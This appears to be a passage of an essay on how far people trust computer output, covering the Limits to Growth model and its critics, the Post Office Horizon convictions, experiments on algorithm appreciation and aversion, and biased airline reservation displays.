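The team had very little worldwide data to set that multiplier. They drew several plausible curves, found that the choice among them hardly changed the model's general behaviour, and adopted what they considered a conservative guess. On that curve, a tenfold increase in pollution has almost no effect on life expectancy, but a hundredfold increase has a large one. The model contains about a hundred such causal links, some much better supported than others.

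In the "standard run", the team assumed no great change in human values or in how the world economy worked, and enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. In the simulation, industry grows and uses up the richest deposits. It then has to spend more and more of its capital on getting resources, until investment can no longer replace worn-out factories. Industrial output collapses, and so do the farms and services that depend on it. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls for lack of food and health care.

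The team also tried more hopeful assumptions. When they doubled the resources, pollution ended growth instead, and it did so again when they added recycling that cut the need for new materials to a quarter. When they also cut pollution from all sources to a quarter, a food shortage caused the collapse. They concluded that, if the trends of the time continued, growth would end within a hundred years, probably in a sudden decline, and that people could avoid this by deliberately stabilising population and capital.

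### The Sussex critics

Freeman and a dozen colleagues at Sussex published a book-length critique in 1973. Freeman called his chapter "Malthus with a Computer", after Thomas Malthus, who had argued around 1800 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. Freeman argued that a computer only works out what follows from the assumptions people give it, so its conclusions cannot be better supported than those assumptions. But people, he said, trust the conclusions more than they would trust the same assumptions in an essay. He named this "computer fetishism" and wrote that the apparent neutrality of a computer model is "as illusory as it is persuasive".

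The logical part is sound, but a computer can still be useful. People often hold several beliefs without seeing what they imply together, and a calculation can show the implications. The Club of Rome report claimed just this, that people could write down their assumptions and let a computer trace the consequences "without error".

The Sussex group tested how much the conclusions depended on the assumptions, but did not test the psychological part. MacNeil (2025) recounts in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* that adding continuous technical progress throughout the model had the effect of "indefinitely postponing the catastrophes". Julien and Freeman (1974) reported in *Malthus in, Malthus out?* that changes to the figures for capital and natural resources affected the results much more than changes elsewhere. They considered the treatment of resources very weak and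 that of capital full of gaps.

One of their examples is the average life of industrial capital, or how long a factory or machine lasts. World3 used 14 years. The Meadows group had calculated that 21 years would bring the world catastrophe forward to 1970. Since that had not happened, they concluded that 14 years was probably right. It is normal to choose a number so that a model fits the past, but many combinations of numbers may fit the same past and give different futures. The example also shows that changing one average, which the team had based on a single year, 1967, could move a date on the printout by decades.

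The MIT team claimed only that growth would end in collapse, and allowed that new numbers could change the date. So this result only seems to contradict the team's statement that even rather large changes in the data did not generally alter the model's "mode" of behaviour. To remove the collapse altogether, the Sussex group had to add a new process, technical progress that continues as long as growth does.

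The MIT team replied that exponential growth naturally becomes possible once a modeller puts in "exponential technologies". They regarded technology as delayed, uneven and dependent on social choices, and accused the critics of treating it as free and wholly beneficial. On this point they were at least as persuasive as their critics. The Sussex version's optimistic results reflected its optimistic assumptions, just as the first model's results had been described as "Malthus in, Malthus out". The two sides disagreed about how quickly technology would respond to scarcity, and running either program could not settle that.

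They also replied that the critics were attacking "the straw man of perfection". They argued that governments base decisions every day on some model, usually one in an official's head that nobody else can examine, and that a written model at least exposes its assumptions to criticism. Sterman (1985), in *A Skeptic's Guide to Computer Models*, defended modelling on similar grounds but asked whether it would remain "the special magic of a technical priesthood". Nelson also used the word "priesthood", although nothing shows that Sterman took it from him.

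In 1972 most readers could not examine these assumptions. The book left out the equations, and Hecox (1976) found in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that the full technical report took more than two and a half years to reach the public. The Sussex group could examine them only because it was one of a few groups to receive an early copy of the report.

Even the full program is hard to criticise. Brian Hayes translated World3 line by line into a modern programming language for his 2012 American Scientist column, *Computation and the Human Predicament*. He counted about 150 equations and more than 400 constants and other values that somebody had to supply. Some of the choices are easy to miss. Food, health services, pollution and crowding all affect life expectancy in the model, and the programmers had to decide whether to add or multiply these effects. If they were added, a total loss of health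 services would remove only one contribution to life expectancy. Multiplying them would let that loss reduce life expectancy to zero, so World3 multiplies them but sets a minimum of 20 years. A reader could accept every published fact about health and still object to that rule, but only after finding it in the program.

### Did the computer make people believe it?

The reception of *The Limits to Growth* offers some support for Freeman's complaint about computer fetishism. Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972) began their *New York Times* review, which has the same title as the book, by quoting extravagant praise, including one columnist's view that the book was "likely to be one of the most important documents of our age". According to Hecox, very few of the early reactions came from a careful reading.

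But Hecox also describes something close to a natural experiment. In 1971 Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who had invented the modelling method, published *World Dynamics*. It also used a computer model, and Hecox judges its essential structure and conclusions to be the same as those of *The Limits to Growth*, but it reached few people outside the scientific journals. The later book was written for general readers, and it had a public relations firm and a launch for 250 guests at the Smithsonian Institution. If a computer were enough to make the public accept a forecast, Forrester's book should have done much better. The comparison is imperfect, since people must hear of a forecast before they can believe it, but it suggests that publicity was a large part of why the public accepted the later book's forecast.

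Not everyone accepted the forecast. Economists at the launch dismissed the study as another version of Malthus. By 1977 there were several computer models of the world, and Keyfitz (1977), in *Understanding World Models*, noted that their results ranged from mass starvation to universal prosperity.

People could give the model too much authority whether or not it was right. Someone who believes a forecast only because a computer produced it has a bad reason, but the forecast may still come true. The critics' doubts could also be wrong. The book forecast about 7 billion people by roughly 2002, which William Page of the Sussex group thought was too low. MacNeil reports that the true figure was about 6.27 billion, so the MIT team's forecast was too high and Page was further off.

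American Scientist reports that Graham Turner compared the model's output with data for 1970 to 2000 and found a close match. This is encouraging for the model but not a severe test, because in the standard run growth continues through those years and the collapse comes later. Other research has supported the wider message. ICREA's *50 years after the Limits to Growth report* summarises a 2025 review that found increasing evidence that continuous growth is incompatible with planetary wellbeing. That is the reviewers' own conclusion, and ICREA is the home institution of one of them. Hayes judged World3 to be more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument, but thought its message worth listening to.

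### The presumption that the computer was working

Readers of *The Limits to Growth* could ignore it, but a court has to decide how to treat a computer's output. English law has had opposite rules on who must show that the computer was working.

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who wanted to use a statement from a computer as evidence in a criminal case first had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement's accuracy. They could meet this requirement without a computer expert. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords allowed a store detective who knew how the tills worked to vouch for them.

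The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing the section in 1997. It thought that certifying complex systems had become impractical, and that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by incorrect data. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in April 2000. The courts then returned to an older common-law presumption that a mechanical instrument was working properly at the relevant time unless there was evidence to the contrary.

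A defendant can rebut this presumption with real evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable. This evidence is hard to get because the person who knows the fault log exists is usually on the other side, and the defendant may not know what to ask for.

The Post Office was then equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. Subpostmasters, who ran most of the branches as their own businesses, had to cover many of the losses. When Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference and often prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

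In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability, had failed to investigate or disclose them properly, and had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute.

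Section 69 might not have saved many defendants even if it had not been repealed. The Post Office could have called a witness to say that Horizon was working, and Fujitsu employees gave it statements of that kind anyway. A duty to hand over the error logs would probably have helped defendants more.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed that April, but Parliament may have changed it by late 2026.

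### Institutions and individuals in the Horizon case

Nelson's account fits the Horizon case better than Weizenbaum's. The Post Office decided to treat every unexplained shortfall as the subpostmaster's fault, and presented that decision as something the computer had established. Horizon can look like an example of Weizenbaum's argument, with a huge system, a ruinous decision and no one to answer for it, but he blamed programs that nobody understood. People at Fujitsu understood a good deal about Horizon's faults and kept a log of known errors. The defendants did not have this information because the organisations that held it did not pass it on.

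The case is much weaker evidence about whether individuals are too ready to believe computers. Many subpostmasters did not believe Horizon. They rang the helpline, recounted the cash and told investigators that the figures were wrong. Some covered the shortfalls from their savings, and some pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding prison. Neither act shows that they trusted Horizon, because they had signed contracts and faced a prosecutor with far more money.

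Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, disputed Horizon's figures at her trial in 2010 and called an expert witness. The jury heard those doubts and convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The jury may have deferred to the computer, but a jury that knows money is missing and hears no proof of a fault can convict without any special faith in computers. Post Office staff had learned of a relevant bug before the trial, but the defence did not hear of it. English law keeps jury discussions secret, so nobody can find out what persuaded the jurors. To test whether the computer made a difference, an experimenter would have to show people the same shortfall twice, once as computer output and once in a clerk's handwritten ledger.

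## Whether people believe a statement more when a computer makes it

By the early 1970s, psychologists had tried a similar comparison, using personality profiles instead of accounts. Some people read a profile of themselves on a computer printout, and others read theirs in handwriting. If people found the same text more convincing as a printout, that would be evidence that they treat computers as authorities.

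### Personality profiles from a computer

The profiles were deliberately vague. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, pointed out that a personality description may be true of everyone, in which case it is no more use for telling people apart than the fact that they have two eyes. He gave 39 psychology students a test and, a week later, a description supposedly based on their answers. They all received the same description, which he had taken largely from a newsstand astrology book, and on average they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the *Barnum effect*, after P. T. Barnum, the circus owner who wanted to have a little something for everybody.

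In 1972 O'Dell tried such profiles on computer printouts, some with real results and some with fake ones. Because he gave everyone a printout, his experiment could not show what the computer added. People might have accepted the fake results without a computer, as Forer's students had accepted their descriptions. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, also doubt that people who accept these profiles are gullible. Most people do tend to criticise themselves, so they are right to agree with a profile that includes this. They would be much less likely to agree with a statement that is true of few people, such as that they had one brown eye and one grey.

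Standing and Keays (1986), in *Computer assessment of personality*, made the test harder by using descriptions built from particular people's answers. They asked 64 people which of 66 traits they had. Three weeks later, they gave each person either a list of traits or a computerised profile, based on their own answers or somebody else's. People rated descriptions of somebody else as highly for accuracy as descriptions of themselves. This is more worrying than O'Dell's result, since a stranger's traits need not fit the person reading them. But the experiment did not include profiles attributed to a human, so it can't show whether people believe a computer more either. People rated the computerised profiles no higher than the plain lists, which is slight evidence that the computer's interpretation added nothing.

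To test whether people believe a profile more when they think it came from a computer, an experimenter has to give the same profile to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one of them that a computer produced it. If 80% of each group accepts the profile, people may be gullible, but attributing it to a computer has not made them more likely to accept it.

Snyder and Larson made this comparison in 1972. Dickson and Kelly report that people rated computer printouts slightly more accurate than handwritten profiles, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the same study, however, people gave higher ratings when the researchers told them a profile had been prepared specifically for them than when they were told it was true of people in general.

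People tend to rate flattering profiles highly whatever the source, so a computer has little room to raise the ratings. Baillargeon and Danis therefore included unflattering profiles as well in their 1984 experiment with 44 people. Earlier research had found that people accept unflattering profiles more readily from someone of high status. Baillargeon and Danis expected the computer to have the same advantage, but found no interaction between source and favourability. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a small effect.

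Orpen and Jamotte (1975) told people that a computer, a psychologist or a fellow student had analysed their test. The average ratings were 3.48 for both the computer and the psychologist and 2.37 for the student, with 29 people in each group. Dickson and Kelly report that these differences were not significant, although a gap of more than a point between groups of this size normally would be. The student's figure may be a misprint. If it is correct, people believed the computer more than the student and as much as the psychologist.

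Rutledge (1995), in *Students' sophistication level and confidence in testing procedures*, first asked 35 students how much confidence they would place in each source. On a scale of 1 to 10, they gave a clinical psychologist with a doctorate 7.2, a clinician with a master's degree 5.5, and a computer 4.9. But when the students received their profiles, the supposed source made no significant difference to their ratings. Their general trust in computers seemed to predict poorly how they would judge a particular statement, though with about a dozen students per source, this is only suggestive.

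None of these studies found a significant advantage for the computer. Together they make a large effect unlikely, at least for personality profiles. But people can check a profile against what they know about themselves, so they have less need to rely on its source. Computers might have more authority where people cannot easily judge the answer themselves.

### Expert systems and wrong advice

An *expert system* is a program that applies rules taken from specialists, usually in the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". In the 1990s several researchers, including Lerch and colleagues in 1997, studied whether people trusted advice from these systems. Will (1991) gave engineers a faulty system. Such an experiment can show whether specialists catch the system's mistakes, but to show that they believe a statement more because it comes from a computer, it must also test whether they would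 catch the same mistakes in a colleague's report.

Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, compared human advisers with expert systems that gave the same arguments. Their 84 participants thought the expert systems were more objective and rational. Researchers in Montreal had heard a similar belief in 1971, that information from computers is "unbiased". Presentation also mattered, as participants thought a problem was easier when advice written as if-then rules was attributed to an expert system.

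People can think an adviser is objective and still reject the advice, but according to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), the participants also agreed more with the same argument when it came from the expert system. We would expect this if people treated computers as authorities, and the profile studies had failed to find it.

Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, then looked at how people come to accept bad advice. He used the *elaboration likelihood model*, a theory of persuasion in which people sometimes weigh the arguments in a message and sometimes rely on a shortcut, such as the reputation of its source. Of his 71 participants, 36 agreed with the expert system's incorrect advice every time. They reported less mental effort, found the cases easier and remembered less than the other participants. Dijkstra concluded that they had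 hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system.

His explanation is plausible, but he did not randomly assign people to think hard or not. Those who always agreed may have been less interested in the task, and might have accepted a person's advice as quickly. The result is good evidence that people accept wrong advice without examining it, which researchers have also found when people use computers to monitor equipment. It is weaker evidence that they do so because the advice comes from a computer.

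### Weight of advice

Counting how often people agree misses cases in which advice moves them only part of the way. For numerical questions, researchers ask for an estimate, show the person some advice, and ask for a final estimate. They then calculate the *weight of advice*:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

Suppose someone first guesses 100, receives the advice 140 and then answers 120. The person has moved 20 of the 40 units between the first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. It is undefined if the advice equals the first guess, because the formula would divide by zero.

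People who give advice a high weight are not necessarily gullible. When the adviser is one randomly chosen person, the best general strategy is to average the two estimates, a weight of 0.5, because their errors partly cancel out. People usually move only 30–35% of the way towards the advice. An average weight of 0.3 might mean that everyone moved a little, or that three people in ten adopted the advice and the rest ignored it.

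Logg and colleagues used this measure to compare advice from people with advice from an algorithm, a procedure for calculating an answer. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the advice "163 pounds", which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below the true weight. The researchers told half the participants that it was the average estimate of people in a past experiment, and the other half that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm.

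The researchers repeated the comparison with other tasks, always giving both groups the same numbers:

| Task | People compared | Weight of human advice | Weight of algorithmic advice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Estimating a man's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predicting songs' places in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Estimating the man's weight, with students | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

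In all four experiments, people gave more weight to the algorithm, which Logg and colleagues call *algorithm appreciation*. The effect was consistent but not enormous. If someone had first guessed 150 pounds for the man in the photograph, the extra 0.15 in the first row would have moved their final answer by about two pounds. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers on judgment and decision making to predict the result of the attraction experiment, on average they predicted the opposite, that people would give more weight to human advice.

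This is the best evidence for computer authority among the experiments described so far, because the samples are larger and only the description of the source changed. But it isn't clear that the participants were making a mistake. They may have assumed that algorithms are usually good at estimating quantities, which is sensible when they knew nothing else about either adviser. In the first experiment, people who were more comfortable with numbers gave the algorithm slightly more weight, which is more consistent with judging accuracy than with being in awe of computers. Relying on the algorithm also improved participants' answers, because its advice was nearly perfect.

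People can also prefer an algorithm to a person and still give its advice too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as coming from one randomly chosen person and the algorithmic advice as coming from the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the human advice a weight of 0.24, when about 0.5 would have been best. They gave the algorithmic advice more weight, 0.34, but fell further short of the ideal, which the researchers judged to be 1, meaning that participants should have abandoned their own guess.

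### People's reactions to algorithms that make mistakes

Four years earlier, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had reported a seemingly opposite result in *Algorithm Aversion*. They asked people to act as business school admissions officers and predict the class percentile that real students had reached. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. At the end, participants chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

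Before that choice, the experimenters randomly assigned the 361 participants in the first study to four groups. One group saw how accurate the model's predictions were for 15 students. Another made its own predictions for 15 students and saw how accurate those were. A third did both, and a control group did neither. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, whether or not they had also made their own predictions.

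The choice cost them money because the model's predictions were more accurate. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model, compared with $1.38 from their own predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The model's advantage was much larger in that task, where the human forecasts had about twice its average error.

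People who saw only the model's results had some reason not to choose it, since its predictions in the first study were off by about 23 percentiles on average and they had no evidence that their own would be worse. That reason was weaker for people who saw both the model's and the human's results. Across all five studies, 83% of them had seen the model outperform the human, yet as a group they were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

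Confidence ratings help explain this. In the first study, average confidence in the model, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own predictions fail did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. In another study, 354 people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, and again, seeing the model perform made them less likely to choose it, so vanity alone doesn't explain the result.

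In the same study, people who had seen how the stranger's predictions turned out also had less confidence in them than people who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues compared models with amateurs, whom participants probably expected to make mistakes. People may judge an expert they depend on more harshly.

The findings on aversion and appreciation are compatible, because Logg and colleagues gave people advice without showing them how accurate the adviser had been. Dietvorst and colleagues' control group, which also saw no evidence of past accuracy, was more confident in the model than in human predictions. As Logg and colleagues complain, many later writers cited the 2015 paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. The paper instead shows that people who start out trusting an algorithm can lose that trust quickly once they see its errors.

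This also helps explain why half of Dijkstra's participants kept agreeing with a system that was wrong. An error reduces trust only if somebody notices it. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true result after every prediction, while people in Dijkstra's experiment who hardly studied the advice had little chance of finding its mistakes. An unreliable program can therefore keep its authority as long as its users have no easy way to check it, which is the situation the early critics worried about most.

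### Confidence in one's own judgment

The two groups of researchers also asked people to make different choices. In most of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants chose between the model's judgment and their own, which people often overrate whether the alternative is a person or an algorithm. Logg and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating the airline task without any feedback. They found that 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own.

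In their second study, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some people for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth and others only for predictions within 5. People with the easier target were less likely to choose the model. They were more confident in themselves, though no less confident in the model. In *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, Bogert gave people the same advice, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or a human crowd, and found that they relied more on the algorithm as the task became harder.

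Logg and colleagues also compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals, mostly US government employees or contractors, who made forecasts more often at work. The questions included whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

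These professionals responded very differently from the officials in Weizenbaum's story, who believed false reports about Cambodia because the reports came from a computer. The difference does not refute Weizenbaum, because the officials were reading a record of past events and had no forecast of their own to defend. But it is a reason to doubt that computers impress everyone equally. Expertise can lead people to dismiss good advice as well as protect them from bad advice.

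### When people prefer a human

*AI aversion or appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people consider whether artificial intelligence (AI) is more capable than a human at the task, and whether the task requires attention to them as individuals. When people saw the AI as more capable and personal attention as unnecessary, they preferred the AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they preferred the human by 0.50 standard deviations.

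By this account, a computer's authority depends on the task. This explains why people trusted an algorithm to estimate a stranger's weight, and why Rutledge's students had little confidence in a computer that was supposed to interpret their personalities. The attraction experiment can also fit the account, even though romance is a very personal subject, because participants were predicting somebody else's taste and didn't need advice that considered their own. But it is easy to make such a case fit afterwards, and the account would be more convincing if researchers used it to predict results in advance.

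Whether people have to act on the advice also matters. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis, which separated people who only evaluated advice from those who had to decide whether to follow it. The first group showed no significant preference between human and AI advice, while the second generally preferred human advice, though less so when the decision had little personal relevance. The 2025 meta-analysis likewise found that appreciation of AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. A patient might therefore rate an AI's health plan as highly as a doctor's but still prefer to follow the doctor's.

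This appears to conflict with Logg and colleagues' results, because their participants did act on the advice by changing their estimates. But those participants usually stood to gain only a chance at a small prize, and the questions had nothing to do with their lives. People would be expected to object least to a computer's advice under these conditions.

### Language models

Language models add a difficulty, because people may not be able to tell a computer's advice from a person's. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes a study in which people rated answers to ethical questions without knowing who had written them. They rated the advice highly overall, and those who saw both human and AI answers could not tell them apart. Even a group of people who work on ethical problems professionally thought highly of the AI's answers.

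ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) reports that in a second study, nearly 650 people initially said they preferred ethical advice from a human, but trusted AI more as they saw more of its guidance. Exposure had the opposite effect in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, probably because the experimenters showed people the students' correct percentiles, while nobody can show people the correct answer to an ethical dilemma. People in the second study could see that the AI's advice was well written and sensible, but they did not see it proved wrong.

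Knowing that a suggestion comes from a computer can also make people less willing to follow it. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues, in which a chatbot sold as well as a professional human agent until it disclosed that it was a machine, after which sales fell. Buying from a salesperson differs from believing a factual statement, because customers know that the salesperson wants their money. Experiments that label political messages as AI-written raise a similar question about whether disclosure makes a message less persuasive.

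Colombatto and colleagues' population quiz had no comparison group that received the same advice from a human, so it cannot show how much the name "ChatGPT" mattered. In October 2026, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* described findings across the literature that still ranged from aversion to appreciation.

### How much of the critics' claim survives

There is good evidence that ordinary people, before they have seen an algorithm make mistakes, tend to give its numerical estimate somewhat more weight than the same estimate from other people. They may have good reasons for doing so, and they often still give it less weight than it deserves. The broader claim that people believe a statement more because a computer made it goes too far, since the profile studies found no reliable effect and people often prefer a human when the advice concerns their own lives.

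The narrower claim still makes some of the critics' examples plausible. Christopher Freeman complained in 1973 that people trusted the forecasts in *The Limits to Growth* because a computer had produced them. Those forecasts were numerical and concerned the whole world rather than any one reader, and few readers had a forecast of their own to defend. Readers would also have to wait decades to see whether the model was wrong. Nobody measured whether they trusted the forecasts more because a computer had made them, but the later experiments suggest that they would have been inclined to.

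## How hidden program choices steer people: from airline screens to search results

A computer can also influence people who give it no special authority, because somebody has to decide what a program shows and in what order. A traveller who distrusts computers will still miss the best flight if it is on a screen they never open. In 1985 James Moor explained why people seldom notice such decisions. One of his examples was an airline reservation system that favoured its owner's flights.

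### Moor's invisibility factor

*What Is Computer Ethics?* (Moor, 1985) argued that a computer can do anything people can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. Users know what they typed and what came back, but usually have only a vague idea of the steps. Moor called this the *invisibility factor* and described three forms of it that matter ethically.

*Invisible abuse* is deliberate misconduct that relies on the computer's hidden operations. When a bank calculates interest, rounding often leaves a fraction of a cent. One programmer had the computer pay these fractions into his own account. Customers who checked their statements would have found nothing odd, since none of them lost as much as a cent. *Computing and the Ring of Invisibility* (Moor and Endicott, 1991) adds the case of Hertz, a car-rental company whose computer allegedly produced two estimates for each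 damaged car, a low one for the repair and a high one for customers and insurers.

*Invisible programming values* are judgments about what is important that programmers build into a program, often with no bad intention. Moor compared a programmer to a builder, who has to settle many things that even a detailed specification leaves open. Programmers sometimes do this without noticing. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had trained on a simulator that could produce malfunctions that depended on one another, but not several independent ones at the same time, which they faced in the 1979 accident. Somebody had in effect decided that operators did not need to practise for this, probably without considering the question.

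Moor used the term *invisible complex calculation* for cases where a computer takes more steps than anyone could inspect. In 1976 mathematicians at the University of Illinois used more than a thousand hours of computer time to prove that four colours are enough for any map. People could examine any part of the calculation, but not all of it. Joseph Weizenbaum had complained about patchwork programs that nobody understands, but Moor's point holds even for a program that its programmers understand completely. Moor found this the most disturbing form of invisibility because the armed forces used computers in decisions about launching nuclear weapons. There might be no time to confirm what the computer reported, but deciding without it might be more dangerous.

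Moor did not conclude that people should distrust computers in general. Not having to watch every calculation is much of the reason for owning a computer, but it also leaves people open to fraud, mistakes and values they would reject. Moor saw a partial remedy in using computers to uncover hidden operations in other computers. This has worked for the four-color map theorem, whose full proof Georges Gonthier checked with another program in 2005. But the remedy works only for people who know where to look, and people who do not suspect that a program contains hidden choices will not look for them.

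### How airlines put their own flights first

American Airlines owned a reservation system called SABRE, and United Airlines owned one called Apollo. From the mid-1970s, the two airlines supplied terminals to travel agents, who used them to look up and book flights on most airlines. *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, shows that in 1983 agents booked about 60% of airline flights, and the American and United systems handled 70% of the domestic revenue that agents booked.

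The systems had to list competitors' flights, because no agent would want a terminal that showed only one airline. The owner could still choose the order. The Seventh Circuit's *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B* (1985), a federal appeals court decision, explains one method with a hypothetical case:

1. Frontier has a nonstop flight from Denver to New York at noon, and United has an identical one at 12:25.
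2. A customer asks a travel agent for a flight at around noon. The agent uses United's system.
3. The system adds a "penalty" of 30 minutes to competitors' flights when it ranks them. It treats the Frontier flight as if it left at 12:30.
4. United's flight now seems closer to noon, so it appears first.

The screen still showed both departure times correctly, and the court thought a moderately alert agent would not be fooled about which flight was more convenient. But many customers don't care much about half an hour, so the agent might offer the first flight listed. Each screen also had room for only eight flights, so a few penalties could push a good flight onto the next screen, which the agent would see only after pressing a button.

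*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, 2014) reports that American's staff called this work "screen science". It was not always subtle, and agents and competitors noticed that the first flight listed was often an American one that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives. When Congress asked about the practice, the airline's president, Robert Crandall, testified that favouring his own company's flights was the main purpose of the system.

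SABRE is a slightly awkward example of invisibility, because the company plainly intended the bias and it was not invisible to everyone. Moor used SABRE to illustrate programming values, and allowed that the programmer might not have intended any abuse. The passenger was least able to see the bias, since he or she heard the agent read out a flight over the telephone and never saw the screen. The agent could see the screen but not the formula, and might not know how many better flights were missing from the display.

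Moor's more lasting point is that even an honest programmer would have had to make choices about what to show. These include whether to list airlines alphabetically, whether to show flights that leave just before the requested time, and how far past that time to search. Every choice helps some airlines and hurts others. The choices aren't all equally good, though, since ranking flights by total travel time at least reflects something passengers want.

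### What a place on the first screen was worth

A 1982 study by American found that agents chose the flight on the first line more than half the time, and a flight on the first screen 92% of the time. These figures don't measure the bias, because even a system that ranked flights perfectly would produce many bookings from the first line, where the best flight would be. According to a later rule on these systems in the Federal Register (1997), the US government's official journal, the first flight gets more bookings partly because it tends to suit the customer and partly because of its position alone. Separating these two effects would require moving the same flight up and down the list.

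Rezendes (1988), in *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry*, told a congressional subcommittee what the Department of Transportation had found about how much extra revenue airlines earned by owning a reservation system. The owners estimated that owning a system raised an airline's revenue by 9–24% before the government banned biased displays in 1984, and by 9–15% afterwards. The Department estimated the later figure at 12–40%.

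The extra revenue fell only modestly when display bias was supposed to end, so either much of the bias remained or the owners were also gaining in some other way. The Department pointed to a "halo effect", the goodwill between an agent and the airline that supplied the terminal. There is good evidence that position matters, but the ranges are too wide to show whether display bias accounted for a large or small part of the extra revenue.

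### The 1984 rules and the ways round them

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, issued rules that took effect in November 1984. Their main provision banned reservation systems from using an airline's identity to select or rank flights. The systems also had to consider a minimum number of connecting airports, and their operators had to charge every airline booking fees on the same terms. United challenged the rules in court and lost.

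Some owners soon found other ways to favour themselves. The ban covered only a system's principal display, so they created biased secondary ones. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, eventually got them to agree to stop. Owners could also choose a ranking criterion that did not mention any airline but suited their own flights. American asked the regulators to make other systems rely less on elapsed time, the time between departure and arrival. Its internal documents showed that ranking by elapsed time tended to put American's flights lower.

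In 1986 Delta accused American of exploiting the same criterion. The Los Angeles Times' *Delta Claims Bias in American's Booking System* reports Delta's claim that American kept two timetables, a realistic one for its own use and one with shorter flight times for SABRE, which would move its flights up the list. American denied this. Delta said the scheme could cost competitors $120 million a year, a figure based on the assumption that each of about 50,000 terminals diverted one $200 round trip a month.

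In 1992, GAO reported in *Computer Reservation Systems* that there was general agreement that bias in the order of flights had been "virtually eliminated". It also described a less conspicuous kind, *architectural bias*. A travel agent might need fewer keystrokes to look up flights on the airline that owned the system, and might get a seat assignment there at once, while another airline took minutes or hours to confirm one. If the agent did not specify an airline, some functions defaulted to the owner. Even with a fair list of flights, a busy agent could find it easier to book with the owner.

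The agreement about how to order flights was premature. In the 1990s Apollo adopted a display that could list a one-stop Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to Burbank well below connecting services that left up to an hour earlier and arrived later. The ranking favoured connections, which the large airlines that owned Apollo mostly sold, without referring to Alaska at all. Alaska estimated that the display would cost it $15 million a year, and in 1997 the Department added rules against such displays.

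By 2004 US airlines had sold their shares in the computer reservation systems, and the Department of Transportation decided to end its regulation of them. Its *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) kept the ban on display bias only until 31 July of that year. The Department chose this even though it found that the systems' operators would probably sell favourable positions if it lifted the ban immediately, and that such bias gave consumers no apparent benefit. It also doubted that travel agents would protect their customers by checking the internet. In a 2001 survey, only 13% of agents with internet access often looked there for lower fares.

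The Department relied instead on competition and its general power to punish deception. In 2016 it issued a new rule prohibiting airlines and ticket sellers from biasing their displays without disclosing the bias. This rule is weaker than the one from 1984, since a company can comply by telling customers about the bias.

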